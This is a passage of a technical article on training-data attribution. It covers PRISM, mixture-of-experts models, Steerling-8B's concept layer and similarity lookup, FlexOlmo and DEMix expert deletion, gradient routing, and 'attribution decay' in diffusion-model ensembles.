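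Guide Labs, the company behind PRISM, also has a commercial interest in the result. Three of the paper's four authors list it as an affiliation, including Adebayo, its co-founder and chief executive, and Ley began the work there as an intern. Ley and Adebayo announced PRISM as an answer to lawsuits and record settlements over training data. Guide Labs promotes its larger model, Steerling-8B, partly on its ability to trace any generated token to training data. Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*, an article on the company's $9 million seed round, lists PRISM among the company's achievements. This commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the headline claim of roughly 500-fold faster attribution rests on five query contexts, one small model and a comparison designed by the company's researchers.

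## Other kinds of sparsity: mixture-of-experts models and concept layers

PRISM's sparsity lowers accuracy and requires training a new kind of model, but many of the largest language models are already sparse. They are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which save computation by using only some of their parameters on each token. If a training token affects only the parts of the model that process it, attribution might be able to ignore the rest.

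### What a token leaves untouched

An MoE layer replaces the usual MLP with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores every expert for each token, and the layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If $S$ is the set of selected experts and $g_i(x)$ is the router's weight for expert $i$, the layer's output for an input $x$ is

$$y=\sum_{i\in S}g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

One example is OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares with an ordinary dense model. It has 16 layers with 64 experts each and selects eight experts per token. About 1.3 billion of its roughly 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

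An expert outside $S$ doesn't appear in the sum, so a small change to its weights leaves $y$ unchanged, and the token contributes no direct gradient to them. We calculate that OLMoE's experts contain about 6.4 billion parameters, and that a single token contributes a direct gradient to about 0.8 billion of them.

The router is harder to differentiate, because an expert is either selected or not. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which treats the selected set as fixed during the backward pass. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a variant that sends gradients to the routing weights of all experts. How the router is handled makes little difference to storage, since it is tiny compared with the experts.

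Fixing the set of selected experts limits what an influence function can predict. Suppose a layer selects the eight experts with the highest scores, and the eighth has a score of 2.00 while the ninth has 1.99. If removing a training example lowers the eighth expert's score to 1.98, the ninth replaces it and the layer's output jumps. A derivative calculated with the old selection can't predict that jump.

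*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) reports a related problem in predicting the effect of replacing one expert with another in a trained model. Predictions improved when they accounted for later layers selecting different experts. Without that correction, sampling more second-derivative information left most of the error. These experiments attributed outputs to experts rather than training data, but removing training data can also change which experts are selected.

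### Why a whole sequence uses every expert

Most attribution methods score whole sequences, and different tokens in a sequence use different experts. Training also usually includes an extra loss that rewards even use of the experts, because MoE models otherwise tend to rely on only a few (*RouterInterp*, 2026).

Suppose routing is perfectly uniform and each token's selection is independent. With eight of 64 experts active, one token misses a given expert with probability 7/8. The probability that a 1,024-token sequence misses it is

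$$\left(\frac78\right)^{1024}\approx10^{-59}.$$

Most of the saving has already gone after a sentence or two.

| Tokens in the sequence | Expected share of each layer's experts used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 65.6% |
| 16 | 88.2% |
| 32 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 99.98% |

Sparser routing doesn't help much at this length. If each token used only one expert in 16, the probability of missing a given expert would still be about $10^{-29}$.

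Real routing is neither uniform nor independent. If an expert handles only one in 1,000 tokens of a certain kind of text, a 1,024-token sequence of that kind has a 36% chance of not using that expert at all. Balancing expert use over a large batch still allows this, because different documents can use different experts. The saving for whole sequences therefore depends on how strongly experts specialise by document.

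(The balancing loss causes a problem of its own. It usually measures expert use over a whole batch, so it can't be split into separate losses for each training example, as the derivation of the influence function requires.)

MoE models make the gradient sweep faster. OLMoE uses only 1.3 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation to about a fifth of what a dense model of the same total size would need. But training computation falls by the same proportion, so a sweep over the corpus still takes about as much computation as one pass of training.

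The gradient for a full sequence still covers nearly all 7 billion parameters and takes up about 14 GB in 16-bit precision. Curvature isn't much easier to store. If EK-FAC treated each expert's weight matrices separately, its eigenvectors and eigenvalues would take up 3.5 times as much space as the expert weights, compared with 4.1 times for the MLPs in OLMo-7B, the dense comparison model. Each of OLMoE's experts also processes only an eighth of the tokens on average, so fitting its factors to the same number of examples would require eight times as much text.

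### Attention links experts that process different tokens

Scoring individual tokens does not avoid this problem, because the loss on a token also depends on the experts that processed earlier tokens. Attention carries those experts' outputs forward, so gradients from the loss on the thousandth token can reach experts that processed any of the previous 999.

Attention also links experts in the Hessian. Suppose expert A processes the first token and outputs a number $a$, while expert B processes the second and outputs $b$. The loss on the first token is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$. Attention then adds half of $a$ to the second token's state, so the loss there is $\tfrac12(b+\tfrac12a-2)^2$. Treating $a$ and $b$ as the parameters, the Hessian of the total loss and its inverse are

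$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

A query that uses only expert B has a gradient of, say, 0 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying this gradient by the inverse Hessian gives −0.5 for A and 1.25 for B, so a training token that affects only expert A can still influence the query. Without attention, the Hessian would be the identity matrix, so the result would stay at 0 and 1.

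The last MoE layer is different because no attention follows it. The loss on a token there depends only on the experts the router selects for that token, and two experts are linked only if the router selects both for the same token. With uniform routing, the router selects a given pair on about one token in 72. PRISM's prototypes also come after all the attention layers, so its co-usage matrix only needs to count prototypes that are active on the same token.

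A method could use the sparsity of the last MoE layer and ignore the others, but Grosse and colleagues found that the more abstract influence came from the middle layers. It could also keep every layer and set the links between experts to zero, much as EK-FAC does with the links between layers. It is unknown how much accuracy either shortcut would lose. Nobody seems to have published influence estimates for an MoE model, let alone checked them by retraining.

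### Whether experts specialise

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) give some indirect evidence in *The Expert Strikes Back*, which compares experts with dense MLPs across 12 models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of code, from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. One neuron was often nearly enough in an expert, but the classifiers usually needed more in dense models. This suggests that neurons in dense models are more polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts.

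The difference grew as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, had less cleanly separated concepts than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%. OLMoE also had more cleanly separated concepts than OLMo-7B, which has a similar total number of parameters.

The method favours MoE models in two ways. For each concept, it uses the best expert in the best layer, and OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons to choose from, compared with 352,000 MLP neurons in OLMo-7B. Each expert's classifiers also saw only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge.

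They also used a language model to label hundreds of experts. The labels mostly described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. A LaTeX expert could help narrow down the sources of a formula. But text on every subject involves common linguistic operations, so knowing that an output used an expert for one of them would barely narrow the search.

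Wang, Li and colleagues compared OLMoE and OLMo-7B during training and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output raised the log-probability of the correct answer, using 906 word pairs such as countries and their capitals. Then they switched off the most important parts of each model and checked how often the correct answer remained among the model's ten most likely predictions.

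| Measurement | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct answers without the top 1% of MLP neurons | about 35% | about 96% |
| Fall in correct answers without the top ten attention heads | under 10% | about 50% |
| Share of importance gains going to the top 1% of MLP neurons | 48.9% | 26.4% |

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that knowledge is more distributed in OLMoE, the MoE model. But in the last row, gains in importance between checkpoints were more concentrated in OLMoE. Its training seems to have strengthened a small core of neurons without making the model depend on them entirely.

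The comparison can't isolate the effect of routing because OLMoE trained on twice as many tokens, with more code and mathematics, and has half as many layers. Its attention heads are also dense, so inactive experts can't directly explain why removing the top ten heads hurt it less. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in training data may have affected the results.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model could store a fact across many neurons that each respond to only one concept. Neither study measured whether a training document affects only a few experts, which would be more useful to know for attribution. If knowledge of a fact is spread over many experts, influence estimation for a query about that fact can skip little of the model.

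Late in training, successive OLMoE checkpoints shared 44% of their most important MLP neurons, compared with 5% for OLMo-7B, measured as the overlap divided by the combined set. Gradients from the finished model might therefore reflect earlier training better in OLMoE, which could matter for attribution methods that use only the final checkpoint. However, a stable ranking of neurons doesn't guarantee stable gradients.

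### Steerling-8B: a sparse layer of concepts

Steerling-8B places its sparse layer at the output, as PRISM does, but starts with concepts that people can name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Guide Labs labelled its training corpus with 33,732 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", and trained the model to detect them. The model also learns 101,196 unlabelled concepts to cover what the labelled ones miss. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time.

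Each concept has an embedding, a vector of the same length as the transformer's hidden state $h$. The model predicts an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept and uses these activations to split the hidden state into three parts:

$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{labelled}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{unlabelled}}+\varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ and $u_j$ are the activations, $K_i$ and $U_j$ are the embeddings, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. As in PRISM, each token's score splits into contributions from individual concepts and the residual. The final model keeps only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones, so a token's score has at most 160 concept contributions.

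This exact split doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, but training pushes the model to rely on them. It randomly drops the residual, so the model must make some predictions from the concepts alone, and it often replaces predicted labels with the correct ones during pretraining.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the concept layer that had no residual, so the hidden state had no direct path to the output. The paper said this version scaled without sacrificing performance. In later tests on models with about 1 billion parameters, Guide Labs found that removing the residual hurt capability enough to justify keeping it.

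Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the predictions. This figure is the concepts' share of the total when the labelled, unlabelled and residual contributions are added by absolute size, so it can overstate the concepts' net effect. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the measure gives 90%, but the residual provides half of the final score of 2. The reported figure also combines the labelled concepts with the unlabelled ones, which have no description written in advance.

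Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size, all trained with at least twice as much computation. Guide Labs compared matched models with and without the concept layer only at smaller scales, so it is unclear how much the layer reduces accuracy at 8 billion parameters.

### How Steerling-8B looks up training data

The concept layer explains which concepts contributed to an output. To connect the output to training data, Guide Labs uses a separate search system:

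1. Before any queries arrive, a text encoder with 0.6 billion parameters turns each of about 11 billion training passages into 1,024 numbers. This is the encoder that labelled the corpus with concepts, and it is separate from Steerling-8B.
2. When Steerling-8B produces a response, the system divides it into passages, runs each one back through the model and averages the hidden states into 4,096 numbers.
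3. A small network with 15 million parameters converts those numbers into the encoder's 1,024-number format.
4. A nearest-neighbour search returns the training passages with the most similar vectors.

Compression reduces each vector in the index from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the index takes up 808 GB. TrackStar's database is more than 100 times as large, although its corpus contains about an eighth as many tokens.

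But the lookup makes little use of the model it is supposed to explain. Guide Labs trained the small network in step 3 to reproduce the text encoder's vector for the same passage. If it did this perfectly, the search would return the same results as running the encoder on the response, and Steerling-8B would not affect them. A passage written by a person would get the same sources as an identical one from the model.

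The concept layer's sparsity may not affect which passages the search returns either. The averaged vector combines the labelled, unlabelled and residual parts, and if they are just added together, the sum is the original hidden state.

This also does not meet a condition that Guide Labs sets for its own method. Guide Labs defines training data attribution as finding passages that the model represents similarly, and says the scores are meaningful by construction if the same encoder is used for search and prediction. The finished system uses different models for search and prediction.

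In one published example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. For a passage about diversification, the search returns three texts about investment risk, each with a similarity of 0.96. All three are clearly relevant, but their identical scores don't rank them, and a corpus of this size probably contains many more similar texts.

The main test of the index measured only whether a search could find passages already in it. Guide Labs searched for 1,000 of these passages, and the correct one appeared in the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression does little harm to the search, but the test didn't use the network that converts Steerling-8B's hidden states or any text the model generated. Guide Labs reports no test of whether the retrieved passages affected the output, either by retraining or by taking an extra training step on them.

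Guide Labs calls the search "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account", and says that computing the inverse Hessian would be intractable at this scale. Even with a good approximation to the inverse, computing gradients for the whole corpus would be a serious obstacle. Pretraining took about 161,000 A100 GPU-hours for roughly one pass over the corpus, and computing all the gradients would take about as long again.

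The concept layer could support a score more like PRISM's. With the residual held fixed, the gradients for the labelled concept embeddings would have the same compact form. Recording the 32 active labelled concepts would take 128 bytes per token, or about 159 terabytes for the corpus's 1.24 trillion tokens, not counting the prediction errors. That is nearly 200 times the size of the current index. The score would have the same weakness as PRISM's, since changing an embedding in the real model changes the residual by the opposite amount.

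## Giving each data source its own part of the model: FlexOlmo and diffusion ensembles

In PRISM and Steerling-8B, any training text can change any part of the transformer, and attribution has to work back from the output to the text. A developer can instead decide before training which parameters each data source may change. If a collection of news articles trained only one component, switching that component off shows what the model does without the articles. This takes one extra run of the model per source and needs no gradients, Hessian or corpus search. Switching off a single source this way isn't possible in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, because the router spreads each source's tokens over many experts.

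### When switching off a component equals retraining

Suppose each source $D_i$ trains its own component $\theta_i$ with random seed $s_i$, and a fixed rule $C$ combines the components into one model:

$$\Theta=C(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n),\qquad \theta_i=\mathrm{Train}(D_i,s_i).$$

Deleting $\theta_j$ gives exactly the model that the same procedure would have produced without source $j$, because the other components would have been the same and would have been combined without $\theta_j$. The resulting change in the query is the leave-one-out effect of the whole source with the seeds held fixed, obtained without a first-order approximation.

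This stops being true if any remaining part of the model also learned from source $j$. Suppose a model predicts a number for each source by adding a shared parameter to one used only for that source. Source A's data are all 2, and source B's are all 6. Gradient descent from zero on both sources gives a shared parameter of 2.67, with −0.67 for A and 3.33 for B. Deleting B's parameter leaves the shared one at 2.67, but training on A alone would have given 1, so the shared parameter still reflects B's data.

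Even exact removal of a source only shows what this modular procedure would have produced without it. An ordinary model trained on all the other sources together might behave differently.

### DEMix: separate experts, shared attention

In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues measured how much such traces matter. They gave a language model eight experts in every layer, one for each domain, such as medical papers or court opinions. During training, every token in a document goes to the expert for that document's domain, but the attention layers and embeddings train on all domains.

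For each domain, they compared the full model with one that had the domain's expert switched off, and with one retrained from scratch with out-of-copyright books in place of the domain's data. The table gives perplexity on the removed domain for five of the eight domains. The last column divides the rise in perplexity from switching off the expert by the rise from retraining.

| Domain | All experts | Expert off | Retrained without domain | Share of retraining effect |
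|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65% |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87% |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128% |
| Web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142% |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83% |

The average looks good partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In six domains, switching off the expert had too small an effect, as we would expect if the shared layers had kept some of what they learned. The effect was too large for news and web text. These domains overlap with others, so the rest of a retrained model can probably make up for some of what the missing expert did. Gururangan and colleagues caution that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten its domain.

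### FlexOlmo: training experts against a frozen model

FlexOlmo avoids the traces by freezing everything the sources share. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed it for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. It starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text.

Each data owner copies this model and adds a second expert to every layer, initially identical to the public one. The owner then trains only the new expert and its router vector on the private data, while the attention layers and the public expert stay frozen. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same public expert, the experts work together reasonably well when they are later combined. In a test with four sources, dropping this coordinated training reduced the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 38.8.

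The router also needs a different design, because it normally has to be trained on all the data at once. Expert $i$ gets the score $r_i\cdot x$ for a token with hidden state $x$. The vector $r_i$ starts as the average embedding of 1,000 of the owner's documents, and the owner trains it together with the expert. To merge the models, a developer combines the experts in one model and stacks their router vectors. Each private expert also gets a negative bias, because its owner trained it alongside the public expert but not the other private ones. To remove a source, the developer deletes its expert and its router vector.

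Shi and colleagues simulated the data owners by training seven experts themselves, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens. The merged model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts, or 20 billion parameters, for each token.

| Test | Public model | Matching expert alone | All eight experts |
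|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | – | 52.4 |

Deleting all seven private experts leaves the public model, so the first column also shows how the merged model performs without the private data. The private sources together add 10 points to the average, a relative gain of 24%. Shi and colleagues report a gain of 41%, which doesn't follow from these averages. Deleting only the news expert made the model worse at news writing but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

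The middle column probably understates how well the experts perform. *FlexMoRE* (2026), a follow-up that replaces full experts with much smaller low-rank ones, notes that Shi and colleagues tested each expert without the public expert it was trained with.

Keeping the sources apart lowers accuracy somewhat. In the four-source test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same data averaged 51.5 with about twice the training compute. With the same compute as FlexOlmo and half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3.

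Deletion of a data source is exact unless the router vectors have all been tuned together, which is an optional last step. Shi and colleagues did this tuning on public texts, some of which they picked for their resemblance to the private data, and it raised the merged model's score from 51.3 to 52.4. But it also leaves a slight trace of each source in the other experts' router vectors, which remains after the source is deleted.

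Shi and colleagues present removing experts as a way to respect licences and opt-outs, and they didn't attribute individual answers. Doing so would be easy, though, because scoring an answer with all experts on and then with each private expert off in turn takes only eight runs. A developer could even test all 128 combinations of the seven private experts to find sources that substitute for each other, which leave-one-out effects miss.

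### Few sources, named in advance

However, this approach can only attribute an output to one of seven large collections. The news expert, for example, represents a dataset of 158 billion tokens, and the architecture doesn't show which article influenced the output. Each additional source needs its own training run and about 4.3 billion parameters, so a thousand sources would bring the model to more than 4 trillion parameters. Low-rank experts would add fewer parameters, but the developer would still have to define every source before training.

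Freezing the shared layers also works less well after pretraining. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) built separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Freezing the shared layers clearly hurt fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they let each expert's training change some or all of the shared layers, then averaged the resulting versions of those layers. The merged model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything.

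Deleting an expert from this model would leave its contribution to the averaged layers in place. A developer who had kept the separate versions could average them again without that expert and retrain the router on only 5% of the fine-tuning data. Morrison and colleagues instead added the experts one at a time. The safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and hardly changed the mathematics score. But the mathematics expert, added earlier, had raised the safety score from 51.3 to 69.5, perhaps because its training included general instruction data. An expert's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate which abilities its data affected.

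### Steering chosen data into chosen parameters

A developer can also reserve part of an ordinary network for certain data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. The model processes the text as usual, but the mask blocks updates outside the chosen region during the backward pass.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter transformer and, wherever the next token was "California", let gradients pass through only one coordinate of the hidden state in the middle layers. After training, that coordinate was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those tokens there. They call this absorption. It helps remove a harmful capability when the labels are incomplete, but it is a problem for attribution because switching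 off a region of the model also removes the effects of texts that nobody assigned to it.

A later variant, selective gradient masking, shows how large this effect can be. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one attention head and 64 MLP units in each layer for biology. The method treats three groups of articles differently:

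- Biology articles update only the reserved parameters.
- A tenth of the other articles train the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so that it learns to work without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole model normally.

Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training removed more biology knowledge than leaving the biology articles out of the training data, at the same level of general performance. Articles on medicine or chemistry also teach some biology, and the reserved parameters had presumably absorbed part of it. The stronger removal is an advantage for safety, though the method takes 5% to 6% more training compute. It also means that the method overestimates how much the biology articles contributed.

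Data can also influence parameters outside the part of the model reserved for it. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, reserved parameters for Spanish and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

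### Removing a single example with overlapping subsets

None of these designs can isolate one document, because each component holds a whole source. Isolating every document with disjoint subsets would require a component for each one. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoid this by using overlapping subsets. Their models generate images, not text. The method goes back to *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), and *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) contained an early version of the 2026 paper's main finding.

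A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image remains. A diffusion ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained diffusion models at every step.

Suppose an ensemble has four components and six training images, and each image trains a different pair of components, as in the STRIDE example. Removing the image that trained components 1 and 2 means switching both off, leaving only components 3 and 4, which were not trained on it. Every other image trained at least one of the remaining components, because no two images share the same pair, so the ensemble loses no other image completely.

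The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of components. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 components out of 20, so 20 components could in principle give each of the 162,770 images in the study's largest training set its own combination. Leave-one-out retraining would take 162,770 models, one for each image.

In WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a reprint of the university's press release, Gifford calls this the first exact method for efficient deletion at large scale. It is exact in that nothing of the deleted image remains, but it differs from retraining the ensemble without that image, which would keep all four components. In the example, switching off components 1 and 2 also doubles the weight of the image that trained 3 and 4. If the output stays the same, the deleted image wasn't needed, but any change may be due to the missing components or the new weights.

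Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles and 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same datasets, which had 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, objects, faces and art. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The two kinds of model rarely differed on this measure by much more than a factor of two in either direction. Ensembles did relatively worse on small datasets, where their images were often blurry, and relatively better on large ones.

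### Attribution decay

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed every training unit in turn, generated the image again from the same noise and recorded the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. In 16 ensembles a unit was a single image, in six it was all the pictures of one person, and in two it was all the works of one artist.

The radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law. The fit was good for differences between pixels ($R^2=0.85$) and looser for differences in meaning ($R^2=0.59$). Dai and Gifford call this shrinking attribution decay. It is more striking because the radius measures the largest change that any removal produces. A larger dataset offers more removals to try, which by itself should make the radius bigger.

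When they divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 parts and always removed one whole part, or about 1% of the data, the radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. The decay therefore doesn't happen only because one image makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. It also persisted when every image appeared equally often during training, and in models that respond to text prompts.

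They checked the method by retraining 1,280 models on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, leaving out one image each time. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This confirms the trend at a very small scale, but it doesn't show that switching off components gives the same result as retraining for any particular image.

The influence rarely vanishes. In a test on purely black and white digits, where two images can match exactly, 14 of 3,731 generated images (0.4%) stayed identical whichever training image was removed. For most outputs, "unattributable" therefore means that every change is small enough to disregard, and that threshold is a judgement. Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's commercial models. This is a long extrapolation, because those models can have a billion training images, about 6,000 times as many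 as Dai and Gifford's largest ensemble.

Their result for similarity search needs less extrapolation. They attributed each generated image to the most similar training image, deleted that image (or everything by the same person or artist) and generated again. If the new image was still most similar to the deleted source, the attribution had been wrong. After they corrected for random changes, these errors were more common with larger training sets. One picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but it barely changed when they removed all of his work. A lookup like Steerling-8B's, which returns the most similar training passages, could fail in the same way.

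### What the decay implies for text

Dai and Gifford suspect that decay occurs because many training images share the same features, so the model can learn those features without any one image. In an interview for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai says that a model might produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without being trained on the painting, if the data contained other traces of it. Yavuz gives parodies as an example.

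If redundancy is the cause, language models should show the same decay, since large text corpora often repeat facts and phrases. Dai and Gifford consider this likely but tested only image models. Earlier results on text are compatible with it. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences about particular facts from Wikipedia, the model's accuracy on those facts fell only slightly, but removing an entire domain from DEMix had a large effect. Attribution to broad sources may therefore remain meaningful for text even where attribution to single documents doesn't.

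An ensemble of language models could test this directly. If each passage trained 16 of 32 components, there would be about 601 million possible sets of 16, enough to give each of C4's 365 million passages its own set. Each component would train on half the data, so if all were full-sized, training would take 16 times as much computation as one ordinary model. Scoring a fixed answer would take little computation, because 32 forward passes provide all the predictions needed to compute the different averages. However, all 365 million scores would come from the same 32 sets of predictions. Two passages that trained nearly the same components would get nearly the same score, whatever they contained, so the ensemble could show that a passage was unnecessary much more reliably than it could identify the passage that mattered.

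Decay also doesn't mean that the training data had no effect. A picture can stay much the same when any one of 744 artists is removed from the training data and still depend on all of them together. This limits the legal argument Dai and Gifford raise, that unattributability would help refute a claim that the model had access to a copyrighted work. Dai finds the implication ironic, telling Yavuz that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

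Memorised passages are the most likely exceptions. Dai and Gifford point out that even image models trained on about a billion pictures produce near-copies of one, at a rate of around one in a million. A language model can hardly reproduce a long, unusual passage that isn't in its training data, so if only one document contains the passage, removing that document should change the output. But removing one of many copies would change little, even if the model has memorised the passage. Removing duplicates from a corpus might therefore make outputs easier to attribute, as Dai and Gifford suggest, even though it usually reduces memorisation.

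Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo for memorisation by giving models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and checking whether any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. The mathematics expert alone reproduced 1.6% of the documents, and the merged model reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which had never trained on this data, still reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings allow only one natural continuation. An output can therefore nearly match a document without depending on it, and running the model again without the mathematics expert would reveal such cases.
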